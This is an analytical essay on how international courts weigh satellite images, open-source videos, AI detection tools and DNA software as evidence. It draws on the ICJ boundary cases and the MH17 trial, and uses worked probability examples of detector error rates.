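Governments in dispute over a border or an attack can take each other to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), where each may file its own images and call its own experts. Froehlich (2012), in *The Impact of Satellite Data Used by High International Courts*, surveys these cases and concludes that international tribunals now accept satellite images. But most of the survey concerns what governments filed. In several of the cases, a government filed images to prove a conclusion that the judges did not reach.

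Images worked best as evidence of slow changes that anyone could see. Botswana and Namibia disagreed about which channel around a river island was the "main channel" that an 1890 treaty had made their border. Botswana filed aerial photographs spanning 1925 to 1997 and satellite images from three years, along with surveys of the river. The court considered depth, width, flow, the shape of the riverbed and navigability, and decided in 1999 that the main channel ran north of the island, as Botswana had argued. Photographs could help with the width, but surveyors had to measure the depth on the river itself.

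In a dispute with Nicaragua, Honduras used images of a river mouth from seven years to show how often sandbanks formed and vanished there. In 2007 the ICJ decided that the coast was too unstable for the usual sea boundary, a line equidistant from both shores. Because the images spanned almost three decades, neither government could easily say that the other had picked a day that suited its case.

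Qatar had less success with individual images in its case against Bahrain. It used a January 1973 picture from the American Landsat satellites to argue that water had separated a large shoal from a Bahraini island before engineers reclaimed land there. It used another from December 1984 to argue that a feature called Qit'at Jaradah disappeared at high tide and so was not an island. In 2001 the court said it could not establish whether a permanent passage had existed between the shoal and the island, and held that Qit'at Jaradah was an island belonging to Bahrain.

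The United States had images taken much sooner after the event in *Oil Platforms*, a case that Iran brought over American attacks on its offshore installations. The United States said it had acted in self-defence, partly because an Iranian missile had hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* in October 1987. Four hours after the strike, American satellites had photographed a missile site in the Faw area, near the Iran–Iraq border. Iran claimed that it had no missile sites there and that the area was almost entirely marsh. Photographs of launchers could not show which missile had left them or where it went. The United States also called an imagery expert and relied on eyewitnesses and missile fragments, but in 2003 the court found the evidence insufficient to prove that Iran was responsible for the attack.

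An image can prove a fact without changing the outcome of a case. Before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, Bangladesh argued that size mattered and used satellite photographs at the same scale to show that its St Martin's Island was 400 times the size of a Burmese island that Myanmar had compared it with. The tribunal's 2012 judgment still gave St Martin's no effect on the boundary beyond the territorial sea, because that depended on the island's position and the law. In other cases, images are of little use from the start because the dispute is about legal documents. Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, for example, asked the ICJ which treaties and other legal titles applied between them in their dispute over islands and borders, and the court gave its judgment in 2025.

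The ICJ can also send its own experts. In 2010, Costa Rica accused Nicaragua of cutting a canal through Costa Rican territory, and relied on a report by the United Nations' satellite analysts about likely damage to wetlands. In a later case over part of the same coast, the judges appointed two experts, who visited it in 2016 and 2017. They reported that there was no longer a water channel between the river and a nearby lagoon. The court adopted this finding in 2018, settling a question about the coast that the governments' own evidence had left uncertain.

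Governments may accept images more readily when they obtain them together. After the court drew a boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria in 2002, the two countries set up a joint commission with United Nations help. Its technical team worked from new satellite images covering 30 kilometres on each side of the line. The images showed villages straddling the border, a problem for both governments that the commission had to try to solve. By then the court had already decided who owned what, so both sides had less to gain from disputing the images.

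### Experts who see what their side expects

A satellite image usually needs an expert to explain it, and one of the parties usually pays the expert. Kwok worries that experts may unconsciously read an image to fit their employer's theory. The court may then focus more on the interpretation than on the data, which favours the side that can afford the most prominent experts. International Justice Monitor's *Satellite Imagery as Evidence for International Crimes* raises a similar concern about groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, which have done much of the ICC's image analysis. These groups have their own agendas and limited budgets, and analysts of atrocities have had no agreed forensic standard to follow.

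An ICTY transcript from the Popović trial shows a defence lawyer asking Ruez in cross-examination whether witnesses' accounts had guided the labels on his images. Ruez answered "yes and no", saying he had visited the area often enough to recognise a bus depot without help. During his earlier testimony, the presiding judge had asked him when he received the American images, according to another ICTY transcript. The timing mattered because an investigator who has already heard where the prisoners stood may find them more easily in a blurred picture.

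Suppose a witness's account is ten times more probable if an execution took place than if it did not, and an analyst's independent reading of an image is five times more probable. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 50, which would raise a 20% belief in the execution to about 93%. If the analyst instead labelled the image from the witness's account, the label adds no evidence, and belief would rise only to about 71%. A judge who sees both exhibits without knowing how the analyst worked may count the same evidence twice.

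A witness who knows the site firsthand can avoid part of this problem. Detektor's *concealment of crimes* (2013) reports that the anthropologist Freddy Peccerelli presented satellite images of two grave sites near Orahovac at the trial of Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb army's commander. Peccerelli's team had dug there in 2000 and found about 150 bodies and other remains, along with 89 blindfolds. He could hardly interpret the images without being influenced by what he knew from the dig, but he could testify about what had been buried there, and the defence could question him about it.

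Several proposed remedies protect the image more than its interpretation. Kwok recommends minimum quality standards, accurate timestamps, training for judges and better protection against tampering. The ICC has tracked its digital evidence with MD5, a 1992 method for calculating a short fingerprint of a file. Cryptographers can now produce two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint. If the accusing army used MD5 for its advance commitments, it could prepare two images with the same fingerprint, one with guns and one without, publish the fingerprint, and decide later which image to reveal.

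Kannegieter, in *Privacy and Veracity Implications of the Use of Satellite Imagery*, is more concerned about who controls the supply of images. The ten largest satellite imagery companies were all based in the United States or countries closely allied with it, and governments press such companies to blur sensitive sites. Kannegieter proposes a United Nations body that would compare images from different companies, and thinks that companies should charge investigators only their reasonable costs. These measures would help an accused army that needs a second picture, but they would not settle an argument about whether a long shape in both pictures was a gun barrel or a log.

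International Justice Monitor's call for standard methods of interpretation is more useful for that, as is the ICJ's practice of appointing experts whom neither side has hired. An easier safeguard is to have analysts mark an image before they hear what the witnesses said. Some forensic laboratories already withhold this kind of information from their examiners. An analyst for either army could work the same way, though the other side would need a reason to believe that the analyst had not been told.

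### Automated change detection

Software can now do some of the image comparison that analysts did by eye for the Srebrenica trials. The volume of evidence gives investigators good reason to use it. Kwok reports that the United Nations body collecting evidence on Myanmar has gathered more than 23 million items, including satellite data.

To detect changes between two images, a program first aligns them so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground. It then corrects for differences in sunlight and viewing angle. A simple program subtracts one image from the other and flags every pixel that changed by more than a chosen threshold. Newer systems use a neural network trained on pairs of images that people have labelled, which teaches it to ignore changes such as harvested crops and longer shadows. Finally, the program groups the flagged pixels into shapes, such as a new pit or a missing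 roof.

Radar satellites allow another method, which works through cloud and at night. For each pixel, the satellite records the strength of the returning echo and its phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. Analysts then calculate the *coherence* of two passes over the same place:

γ = |Σ *s*₁*s*₂\*| / √(Σ|*s*₁|² × Σ|*s*₂|²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the complex numbers that record strength and phase on the two passes, the asterisk marks a complex conjugate, and the sums cover a small window of neighbouring pixels. A value near 1 means that the surface has hardly changed, while a value near 0 means that the two echoes are almost unrelated. Coherence usually stays high for an intact building, so a sharp drop after months of high values may mean that the building has collapsed. Trees have low coherence even in peacetime because their leaves and branches move, so this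 method is much better at finding demolished houses than at finding howitzers in a wood.

The researchers Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek have used radar coherence to map probable building damage in Ukraine and Gaza. Anyone can download the images they worked with, which come from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. These satellites pass over the same ground every 6 or 12 days, depending on how many are operating, so an analyst can often narrow the date of the damage to less than two weeks. In a case like *Ntaganda*, that could help prosecutors who have only a late photograph. This regular coverage also partly addresses International Justice Monitor's complaint that commercial satellites often take no picture of a remote area at the critical time because nobody has ordered one.

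But a drop in coherence does not show what caused it. Shelling and bulldozing can both flatten a house, and one may be a war crime when the other is not. Froehlich cites an analysis of radar images of the Adriatic that found 200 to 250 "possible" illegal oil spills a year between 1999 and 2002. The word "possible" was justified, since analysts cannot tell from a dark patch on the water which ship left it.

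In the *Krstić*, *Popović*, *Tolimir* and *Ntaganda* cases, the judges weighed images that people had interpreted. They did not rule on how a court should treat the output of an automated change detector, so their judgments offer guidance only by analogy. Following *Tolimir*, a court might accept a damage map whose makers kept their software secret if analysts confirmed the damage in sharper images or witnesses described it.

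That would be manageable for one village. If a map marks tens of thousands of buildings, nobody can check each one, and the prosecution would have to examine a random sample and generalize from it. The threshold would matter too, because a lower one puts more buildings on the map. The judges would then depend on the detector's measured accuracy, which nobody had to establish for the photographs of Srebrenica's graves.

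## How photos and videos found online came to stand up in court

A satellite image usually reaches a court from a company or government that can vouch for the camera, but a video found online may come from an anonymous account, and whoever filmed it may have supported one side in the war. *Open-source evidence* is evidence drawn from material that anyone can obtain, such as posted photos and videos. It lets investigators see places they cannot visit, but the accused side has good reason to ask who made it and why. If a villager posts a clip of a lorry towing a howitzer through the disputed strip, the accused army may reply that the clip is two years old, that it shows another country, or that the villager works for the enemy.

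Investigators can often answer the first two objections without identifying the villager, by comparing the clip with things the villager did not control, such as the position of the sun. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, is the standard guide to this work. It covers methods and principles rather than particular software, so that it stays useful as software changes.

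### Saving a post before it disappears

Online evidence often disappears because users delete it or platforms remove it. Graphic footage, which may be the best evidence of a crime, is among the material platforms are most likely to remove. Under the Berkeley Protocol, an investigator who expects a post to disappear should save the best available copy first and finish checking it later.

For use in court, the investigator should save at least the web address, the page's underlying code and a dated capture of the whole page. Good practice is to also save the video file, its *metadata* (information such as when a camera recorded it) and any comments that help explain the video. The investigator also notes who collected the material, from which computer, and under what assumed identity, if any. A program then calculates the file's hash value, or fingerprint, so that any later change will show.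 The original stays untouched in storage while analysts work on a copy.

These records help answer the charge that investigators altered the video after they found it, but not the charge that someone had forged it earlier.

### Finding the place and the time

A camera may record the time and its coordinates in the file, but social media platforms often strip this information from uploads. Investigators then have to work from the picture itself.

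*Geolocation* means finding where a photo or video was taken. An analyst lists distinctive features, such as a water tower, a bend in the road and a row of pylons, and searches maps and satellite images for a place that has all of them in the same arrangement. Few places will match, even if each feature is common. The way near and far objects line up in the image then shows where the camera was. If two cameras in different places recorded the same distant object, the analyst can roughly locate it by drawing a line from each camera towards it and finding where the lines cross.

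*Chronolocation* means working out the date and time. If an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon, *e*, is given by

tan *e* = *h* / *s*

In eastern Ukraine in mid-July, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow of about 9 metres at 15:20 and about 13 metres at 16:20. The direction of the shadow shows whether it is morning or afternoon. But the sun follows almost the same path in late May, so investigators cannot distinguish the two dates by the shadow alone. Weather records may help if it rained on one date and the picture shows a clear sky. A clip must also have been filmed before it was first uploaded, so one that was online on 17 July cannot show an event of 18 July.

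If the villager's clip passes these checks, the accused army can no longer plausibly say that the clip shows another country or another year. The army can still say that the howitzer belonged to someone else, or that its enemy staged the scene with a captured gun.

### Weighing a source nobody can name

The Berkeley Protocol treats an author's identity as helpful but not generally critical. An investigator can read an anonymous account's older posts for signs that the person lives in the area or has links to either army. Precise claims are worth more than vague ones because they are easier to disprove. An investigator can check the time, place and direction in "A lorry passed the school at four, heading north", but has almost nothing to check in "enemy guns are everywhere".

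Corroboration provides the strongest support, but investigators have to check that the sources are independent. Ten accounts that repost one clip count as one source. Investigators can rarely be sure that they have found the original, because people may have shared it privately before anyone posted it. The guide recommends describing the earliest copy they find only as the first copy found online.

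Investigators can also mislead themselves. They should write down their search terms and assumptions, and it helps to decide early what would count as evidence of innocence. Even a careful search only finds what people filmed and posted. Sexual violence often happens in private, so it leaves far less evidence online than an eviction does, and people without phones may leave none.

### The evidence on flight MH17

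On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Ukrainian forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists there, and Russia blamed Ukraine. A Joint Investigation Team from several countries, including Ukraine, gathered evidence, and Dutch prosecutors charged four men who had served with the separatists. None of the four attended the trial, and only one, Oleg Pulatov, sent lawyers.

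In November 2022, the judges of the District Court of The Hague summarised their reasoning aloud (*Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022). They relied on several pieces of evidence, none of which proved the whole account, to find that a Buk, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile, had hit flight MH17, and that the missile's crew had fired it from a farm field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory.

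The location came partly from photographs of a smoke trail. A resident of the nearby town of Torez took one set from a balcony and put the time at 16:25. Dutch forensic scientists examined the pictures, the camera and its memory card and found no sign of tampering, and the Dutch meteorological institute verified the time. Two more photographs, by an unidentified photographer, turned up online. Their files carried the time 16:22, and landmarks placed the camera in a block of flats in the centre of another town, Snizhne. Each picture gave only a direction, but after allowing for the slope of the land, the judges found that the lines crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi. Anyone can change the date on a file, so the anonymous pictures would have been weak evidence alone. They counted for more because they agreed with the Torez pictures, which experts had examined along with the camera.

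Satellite images of the field from 16 July and from 20 and 21 July showed that a dark triangular patch had appeared in one corner between those dates, with tracks leading into it. The tracks were more than three metres wide, similar to those of a Buk launcher. The meteorologists had judged from the wind direction that this corner was the most likely launch point. A journalist who filmed the patch on 22 July described traces of fire. The images could not show which day the ground had burned, or that a missile had burned it.

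A separatist fighter, whom the court called M58, said he had been beside the field. He described a loud explosion, a missile that zigzagged upwards, and a Buk launcher with one missile missing. His accounts changed between interviews, and the judges gave little weight to his memory of times, distances and altitudes. But they trusted him on what he was least likely to forget, such as the fighters' joy at hitting a military plane and their horror on learning that it was an airliner. Investigators had also confirmed his service with the separatists, partly from unpublished information, so he could not have taken his whole account from the news.

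Other evidence traced the launcher's journey. In intercepted calls that morning, separatists said a Buk was on its way and had to go to "Pervomaiske". Photos and videos from Donetsk and three towns to the east showed a launcher on the same Volvo trailer with a white cab. Another video showed it driving under its own power a few kilometres from the field. The calls linked men to the transport, and their phones connected to masts along the route. A video from Makiivka, near Donetsk, showed four missiles on the launcher, and a video from Luhansk early the next morning showed one missing.

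The phone evidence had gaps. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service said in its *Closing speech of the Public Prosecution Service day 2 (21 December 2021)* (2021) that the wiretap on Leonid Kharchenko, who escorted the launcher, picked up none of his conversations after 14:10, about two hours before the crash. Phone mast data could not fill that gap alone. Both sides in court agreed that such data cannot by itself show a phone's exact position, according to the Service's *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022).

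The last evidence linking the missile to the crash was metal from the aircraft and the dead. A fragment from a crew member's body was an incomplete bow tie, a shape found only in a newer type of Buk warhead. Experts also matched a green lump in the groove of a cockpit window and a coiled strip in the frame to parts of a Buk missile. Somebody could have left loose missile parts at the crash site afterwards, so prosecutors and defence agreed that they counted for less than pieces embedded in the wreckage or the bodies.

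The evidence showed what had happened much better than it showed who was to blame. The judges could not say who had ordered the launch or why, and they thought the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military plane. They convicted Kharchenko and two men senior to him, Sergey Dubinskiy and Igor Girkin, of murder. They acquitted Pulatov, who had seen the launcher that day, because nothing showed that he had taken an active part in using it.

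### Calls supplied by Ukraine's security service

Most of the telephone evidence came from the SBU, Ukraine's security service, which was working for one side in the war. It had been tapping separatists' phones for months and published some of the calls on the evening of the crash. Pulatov's lawyers complained that the prosecutors had followed the SBU's early statements and obtained much of their evidence from or through it.

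The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of telecommunications* describes how investigators checked the calls. They measured mobile coverage at relevant places to see which masts a phone there would reach. They asked phone companies in other countries for their records of international calls and compared these with the Ukrainian data. They also asked people on the recordings whether they recognised their own voices, and compared what callers said with public reports from the same days. Forensic experts examined specific claims of manipulation at the investigators' request.

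The foreign records were probably the most useful check against forgery because the SBU could not edit them. They could confirm that two phones were connected at a certain time, but not what the callers said.

Misleading selection was harder to rule out. The SBU had picked the first relevant calls, and an intelligence service can withhold a recording that contradicts the ones it releases. The prosecutors replied that they had started from each incriminating call and listened to others on the same line and by the same people. Investigators from outside Ukraine had chosen most of the calls they analysed from a much larger collection. That reduced the risk, but the larger collection presumably also came from Ukraine.

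The District Court of The Hague accepted this approach. It noted that the prosecutors had openly marked SBU material as such, which had led them to verify it. By then the prosecutors could say that neither they nor Pulatov's defence saw any reason to doubt that the calls were authentic. Pulatov argued instead that the speakers had lied to make Ukraine think they had a working Buk. The judges found this totally implausible, since the other evidence showed a real launcher on the road and a missile fired from the field.

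Pulatov's change of argument is a modest example of a hostile party accepting evidence. As a defendant, he had a great deal to lose, and the checks seem to have left his lawyers with a stronger case about what the calls meant than about whether they were real.

### Evidence from the missile's manufacturer

The defence relied on Almaz-Antey, the Russian state-owned company that designs and makes the Buk. Its calculations put the launch near Zaroshchenske, a different village. Nobody in the case knew the weapon better, but Russia denied any involvement, and Western governments had imposed sanctions on the company over MH17.

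The District Court of The Hague did not treat the company as an independent expert, and noted that Russian authorities had repeatedly produced material about the crash that was forged or showed clear signs of tampering. But the judges said they would give the company's findings value, despite its ties to the Russian state, if its reasoning was transparent and other experts could verify and reproduce it. Experts from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the Belgian Royal Military Academy agreed that they could not follow the company's methods, so the judges gave its calculations no weight. An American agency hired by the defence had repeated the company's conclusions without doing its own investigation, so its work added hardly anything.

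The judges dealt with the company's more specific arguments on their merits. Almaz-Antey said the 5.7-gram bow-tie fragment was too light to have come from a piece that weighs 8.1 grams when whole. But when experts detonated a complete Buk missile in a test, some of its bow-tie pieces weighed only 2.5 grams afterwards. The defence also suggested that a Ukrainian crew near Zaroshchenske had aimed at an Air India plane to the east and hit MH17 by mistake. The judges answered that the Air India plane was already out of range, and that a radar pointed east could not have illuminated an airliner approaching from the north-west.

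This test is demanding, but an interested party can pass it. The SBU had as strong an interest in the outcome as Almaz-Antey did, but outsiders could compare its recordings with records held elsewhere, while Almaz-Antey asked the court to rely on its experience as a manufacturer. An army that offered these judges its own detector's output would need to let other experts reproduce the result, rather than cite its experience building howitzers.

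### Why the judges rejected the claim of fabrication

Some of the accused suggested, though never in court, that someone had faked the images and recordings. The judges called it "inconceivable" that anybody could have fabricated so much evidence, of such different types, so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. Experts in several disciplines, from countries outside the conflict, had looked for tampering and found none.

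The variety of the items and the speed with which they appeared are a better answer than their number to a doubter who thinks that one conspiracy produced them all. Adding more items does little to answer that doubter, just as repeated reports from one suspect detector would not convince an accused army. If the SBU had invented the calls it released on the evening of 17 July, it would have had to make them fit videos filmed by strangers, marks that satellites would record days later, and metal that doctors had yet to find in a body. The argument is weaker for evidence that emerged later, since a lying witness could have studied what was already public. It also depends on how hard forgery was in 2014, and generative AI has reopened the question of how hard forgery is.

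The court was much less pleased with the prosecutors' publicity. In May 2022 the prosecutors launched a website presenting their evidence to the public, with no mention of the defence's detailed objections. Less than two hours earlier, the judges had relaxed a restriction on which documents relatives could receive, on condition that nobody used them outside the proceedings. According to *The MH17-judgment* (van Oosten and Moerdijk, 2023), the judges saw the website as "an unsubtle attempt" to win over the world. They held that it had not made the trial unfair but that it did breach due process, a finding that anyone who already thought the Dutch authorities biased could now quote.

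### Russia's response and the findings of 2025

Russia rejected the verdict as "politically motivated", according to DutchNews.nl (2022), and has refused to hand over the two Russians among the convicted men. The trial concerned individuals, so Australia and the Netherlands pursued the Russian state before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. In May 2025, the council found their claims "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. The claims rested on a treaty article that prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

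The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion on 9 July. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025), it held Russia responsible for the downing, the deaths, and the further suffering Russia caused relatives by denying involvement and obstructing the investigations. The headnote to the court's *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) records that the judges drew inferences from the limited access given to independent monitors. A court may therefore hold missing evidence against a state that keeps observers out. *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said Moscow would ignore the ruling.

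Russia appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) examines this procedure. According to The Moscow Times (2025), Russia argued that investigators had disregarded its evidence and that the aviation treaty does not apply in armed conflict. The second argument could succeed regardless of who fired the missile.

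In November 2026 Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, said the appeal aimed to expose the bad faith and bias of the investigators and courts that had blamed Russia. She listed nine grounds of appeal and said the case had reached the merits, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. Russia also complains that the ICAO council took the Joint Investigation Team's results on trust and refused to order its own independent investigation.

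Three bodies have accepted the case against Russia. Russia has not, which fits the sceptics' view that a hostile party rejects whatever hurts it. But Zakharova also said she was sure that the International Court of Justice would be impartial. If that court rejects Russia's appeal, Russia will find it harder to blame bias, because it chose the court itself.

### What AI adds to the search

People picked out the calls and videos in the MH17 case by listening and watching. AI tools can now do much of the initial work by transcribing and translating calls, searching video for a white-cabbed lorry, or suggesting where someone took a picture.

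A tool can be very good for searching even when its results are poor proof. Suppose an archive holds a million videos, 100 of which show a missile launcher, and a detector flags 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It will flag 95 videos that show a launcher and about 20,000 that don't, so only about one in 210 flagged videos shows a launcher. Investigators can skip 98% of the archive, but a flag alone proves almost nothing, and a court would want to see the video.

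Location tools work in a similar way. In June 2025 Bellingcat, a research group that had collected open-source evidence on MH17, asked 20 AI models to locate the same 25 photographs. Only three, all from OpenAI, did better than Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool, and not by much. Newer models have since replaced them. Even a model that is often wrong can save an analyst days, because checking one suggested village against satellite images takes much less time than searching a whole province. Once the water tower, road and pylons in the photograph all match the satellite images, the other side can repeat the comparison, so it no longer matters how the model came up with the village.

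A model's identification of a munition is harder to check in this way. The model may match a piece of metal in a photograph to a type of warhead, but many fragments look alike, and an explosion bends and breaks them. In the MH17 case, experts also analysed what the metal was made of, which a photograph cannot show. If nobody recovers the fragment, a court may have only the model's answer and an expert's opinion based on the same photograph.

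Investigators cannot easily check what a tool missed. In the example above, the detector misses five videos of launchers, and one of them might show the launcher in the other army's hands. To find such a video, the accused side would need its own search tool and access to the archive. The Hague judges relied partly on a similar safeguard. Pulatov's lawyers had received or could inspect many documents outside the prosecution file, and they quoted only a few.

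### Draft principles for international courts

Lawyers and technologists met in The Hague in July 2025 to draft non-binding guidance on evidence that AI has affected. Starling Lab's *Legal Experts Are Racing to Keep International Courts Ahead of AI* (2025) describes the result as "Preliminary Guiding Principles" for immediate use by courts and investigators.

Rewald and colleagues, who helped to organise the meeting, think the Berkeley Protocol needs additions because its checks assume a human source and a link between the file and a real event, and generative AI can now invent both. They also say that it does not cover the bias and opacity of the AI tools that investigators use. The second criticism is slightly unfair, because the Protocol warns of bias in deep learning and says that investigators should record the name and version of any automated monitoring tool and what they entered into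 it. But it does not say how accurate a tool must be, or what to do when nobody can explain its answer.

The draft has eight principles, or "pillars". Four adapt existing ideas: auditability, corroboration, provenance and prejudice. The other four are explainability, literacy, collaboration and independence, and Rewald and colleagues had not yet set them out in detail.

The principle on corroboration guards against asking for too much as well as too little. Investigators who distrust every digital file may spend their time confirming what is already well supported, or leave good evidence unused. The principle on prejudice covers realistic images, which can influence people even after they learn that the images are synthetic. One remedy is to have experts check where a video came from before the judges watch it. The same principle also covers the risk that judges will defer to an AI analysis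 because it looks technically advanced.

Auditability matters most for AI outputs. Under the draft's "explainable-enough" standard, investigators would record which tools they used and make the method as reproducible as technical limits allow. The Hague judges applied a stricter test to Almaz-Antey, which could not have excused an opaque calculation by saying that full transparency was technically impossible. The lower standard is reasonable for a tool that only finds a video, since everyone can then examine the video. But if the output is itself the evidence, as when a model identifies a munition from a blurred frame, a hostile party could fairly object that the output faces a looser test than a missile manufacturer's calculations did.

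## Whether error rates measured in tests hold in a disputed case

If nobody can explain how a model recognised a munition in a blurred frame, whoever offers the result has to rely on how often the model has been right before. The note to draft Rule 707 would allow American judges to accept that reliance on past accuracy. The accused side still has to decide how far an error rate from somebody else's test applies to the case at hand.

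A validation study estimates how often a howitzer detector misses real guns and how often it reports guns in empty scenes. Suppose the testers use 100 empty scenes and get two false alarms. The measured false alarm rate is 2%, but the result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%. If the true rate is 7%, a report of a violation has a likelihood ratio of about 14, instead of the 47.5 in the earlier example. Even with no false alarms in 100 scenes, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

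A bigger test narrows that range, but it does not help if the test scenes are unlike the disputed one or the developer chose scenes that suited the detector. A good result can also mislead when the target is rare, as launchers were in the archive of videos.

### When most buildings are intact

Suppose a damage detector catches 95% of destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 2% of intact ones. It scans a town where 100 of the 10,000 buildings are destroyed. It flags 95 of those, but it also flags 198 of the 9,900 intact buildings, so only 32% of its flags are right. The table shows how the same detector would perform in towns with more or less damage.

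| Destroyed, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 47.5 in every row, and only the starting odds differ. An accuser who published all 293 flags from the second town as destroyed buildings would report nearly three times as many as were destroyed.

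Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the total, even without knowing which flags are wrong:

share destroyed = (share flagged − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02)

For 293 flags, the formula gives 1%, or 100 buildings, which is correct. But if the roofs in this town are unusual and the true false-alarm rate there is 3% instead of 2%, the detector will flag 392 buildings and the formula will give about 206 destroyed, roughly double the true number.

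A detector's flags are more likely to be right where damage is widespread. *HASTE* (2026) describes a map of about 72,000 buildings on the Venezuelan coast, made after the earthquakes of June 2026. Cloud hid 3,000 of the buildings, and 8,400 were flagged as damaged. If the detector in the example had flagged that many, about 85% of its flags would have been right. The real system probably also misses damage, because it ignores rubble that falls outside a building's outline. Where overlapping satellite pictures led to different results, the mapmakers recorded the disagreement for each building, so a reviewer can see which buildings to check first.

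### Damage maps of unfamiliar places

The 2026 BRIGHT challenge, a competition in mapping damaged buildings, tested whether systems that score well on familiar disasters also do so on new ones. Teams first competed on unused images of disasters they had trained on, then on images of two disasters none of them had seen. According to *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026), every team did far worse in the second round. The winner of the first round fell from 0.513 to 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the leading teams lost between 70% and 86% of their scores. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35, so first-round results were also a poor predictor of which system would do best in the second.

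Teams could submit up to 20 entries a day in the first round, so some had probably tuned their systems to the test. The second-place team had anticipated this problem. When it trained its system on every disaster but one and tested it on the one left out, the score fell from 0.267 to 0.148.

Error rates also depend on the type of damage. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested a system on Sentinel images. It did well on wildfires, floods and tsunamis, which change large continuous areas, but found none of the damage from an earthquake in Mexico. The damaged buildings were small and scattered, and each pixel covered ten metres of ground, so human analysts could not see the damage either. An average score over all the disasters would have hidden this failure. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues,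 2026) criticises the use of a single score to summarise such systems.

Many published scores come from the easier kind of test, in which the test data closely resemble the training data. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) introduced a dataset of 922 pairs of satellite images and split them at random, with 554 for training and the rest for validation and testing. The test images therefore show the same cities as the training images, from the same satellite and the same two years. A good score is some evidence of the model's accuracy on other images of Gaza from that period, but very weak evidence of its accuracy on images of a town in Ukraine.

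A system that needs no training on the new disaster avoids this problem, but so far it has been less accurate. *RAPID* (2026) tested one that uses several AI agents to grade how badly a disaster has damaged a place. On three sets of images, the 95% confidence intervals for its best accuracy were 55–70%, 51–67% and 53–65%. An army accused of destroying a village could fairly reply that such a system gets the severity wrong about four times in ten.

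### How software weighs a DNA mixture

Courts have had much longer to argue about software that interprets DNA mixtures. A swab from a gun's grip may carry DNA from several people. The laboratory copies the DNA at about twenty locations where people differ and produces a chart in which each peak represents one genetic variant. A person has at most two variants at each location, so more than two peaks there suggest a mixture. When there is very little DNA, some peaks go missing, and contamination or the copying process adds others.

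The software tries out many combinations of genetic profiles and gives each a weight, according to how well it would explain the peaks. It then calculates how much more probable the peaks are if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. In the simplest case, with one unidentified contributor, the likelihood ratio at one location is

LR = *w*ₛ / Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *w*ₛ is the weight of the suspect's profile, and the sum adds up every possible profile's weight times its frequency *p* in the population. Suppose the suspect's profile has a weight of 0.7 and 5% of people share it. One rival profile has a weight of 0.2 and a frequency of 2%, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a frequency of 10%. The denominator is 0.035 + 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.049, so the ratio is 0.7 / 0.049, or about 14.

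The program multiplies the ratios from all the locations, so small differences in the weights grow quickly. If two programs differ by a factor of 1.7 at each of 21 locations, their final answers differ by a factor of about 70,000.

The Federal Judicial Center, which trains American federal judges, warns that the ratio is not a probability of guilt or innocence. If 10,000 people were equally likely to have left the DNA before the test, a ratio of 1,000 in favour of one of them leaves only about a 9% chance that it was his. Human choices also affect the ratio. According to *When algorithms testify*, an analyst oversees the important decisions, including how many people the software should assume are in the mixture.

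### Two programs, one sample

In a federal drug case in California, analysts ran the two programs most common in American laboratories, STRmix and TrueAllele, on DNA from the same drug package. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that both results favoured the defendant, but by very different amounts. In the STRmix analysis, the evidence was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA than if he had. In the TrueAllele analysis, it was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable, depending on the comparison population. A prosecutor who had been 90% sure that the DNA was the defendant's should have lowered that to 27% after the STRmix result, and to almost zero after the TrueAllele result.

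Thompson compared the results at each location and traced the gap to small differences in the programs' settings and assumptions. These included how tall a peak must be to count, how much DNA each person contributed, and a special procedure TrueAllele used at some locations. Laboratories had validated both programs, but Thompson concluded that a validation study has to use samples that closely resemble the evidence.

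TrueAllele's developer and two colleagues replied in a letter to the journal, *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024). They said the programs' results differed because the programs had received different amounts of data. TrueAllele used 210 peaks, while STRmix had only 24, because the laboratory had set it to ignore peaks below a certain height. When they reran STRmix with different cut-offs, its ratio ranged from 3.35 to 30.5 million, always in the defendant's favour.

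This explains much of the gap but does little to reassure a suspicious reader, since changing one setting altered the answer by a factor of about nine million. More data also didn't always produce a stronger result, as STRmix gave 30.5 million with 38 peaks and only 4.8 million with 54. The letter also gives TrueAllele's chance of a false exclusion in this case as one in 222 million. Nobody could have counted errors that rare in a laboratory. The figure comes from the program's own statistical model, so its accuracy depends on that model.

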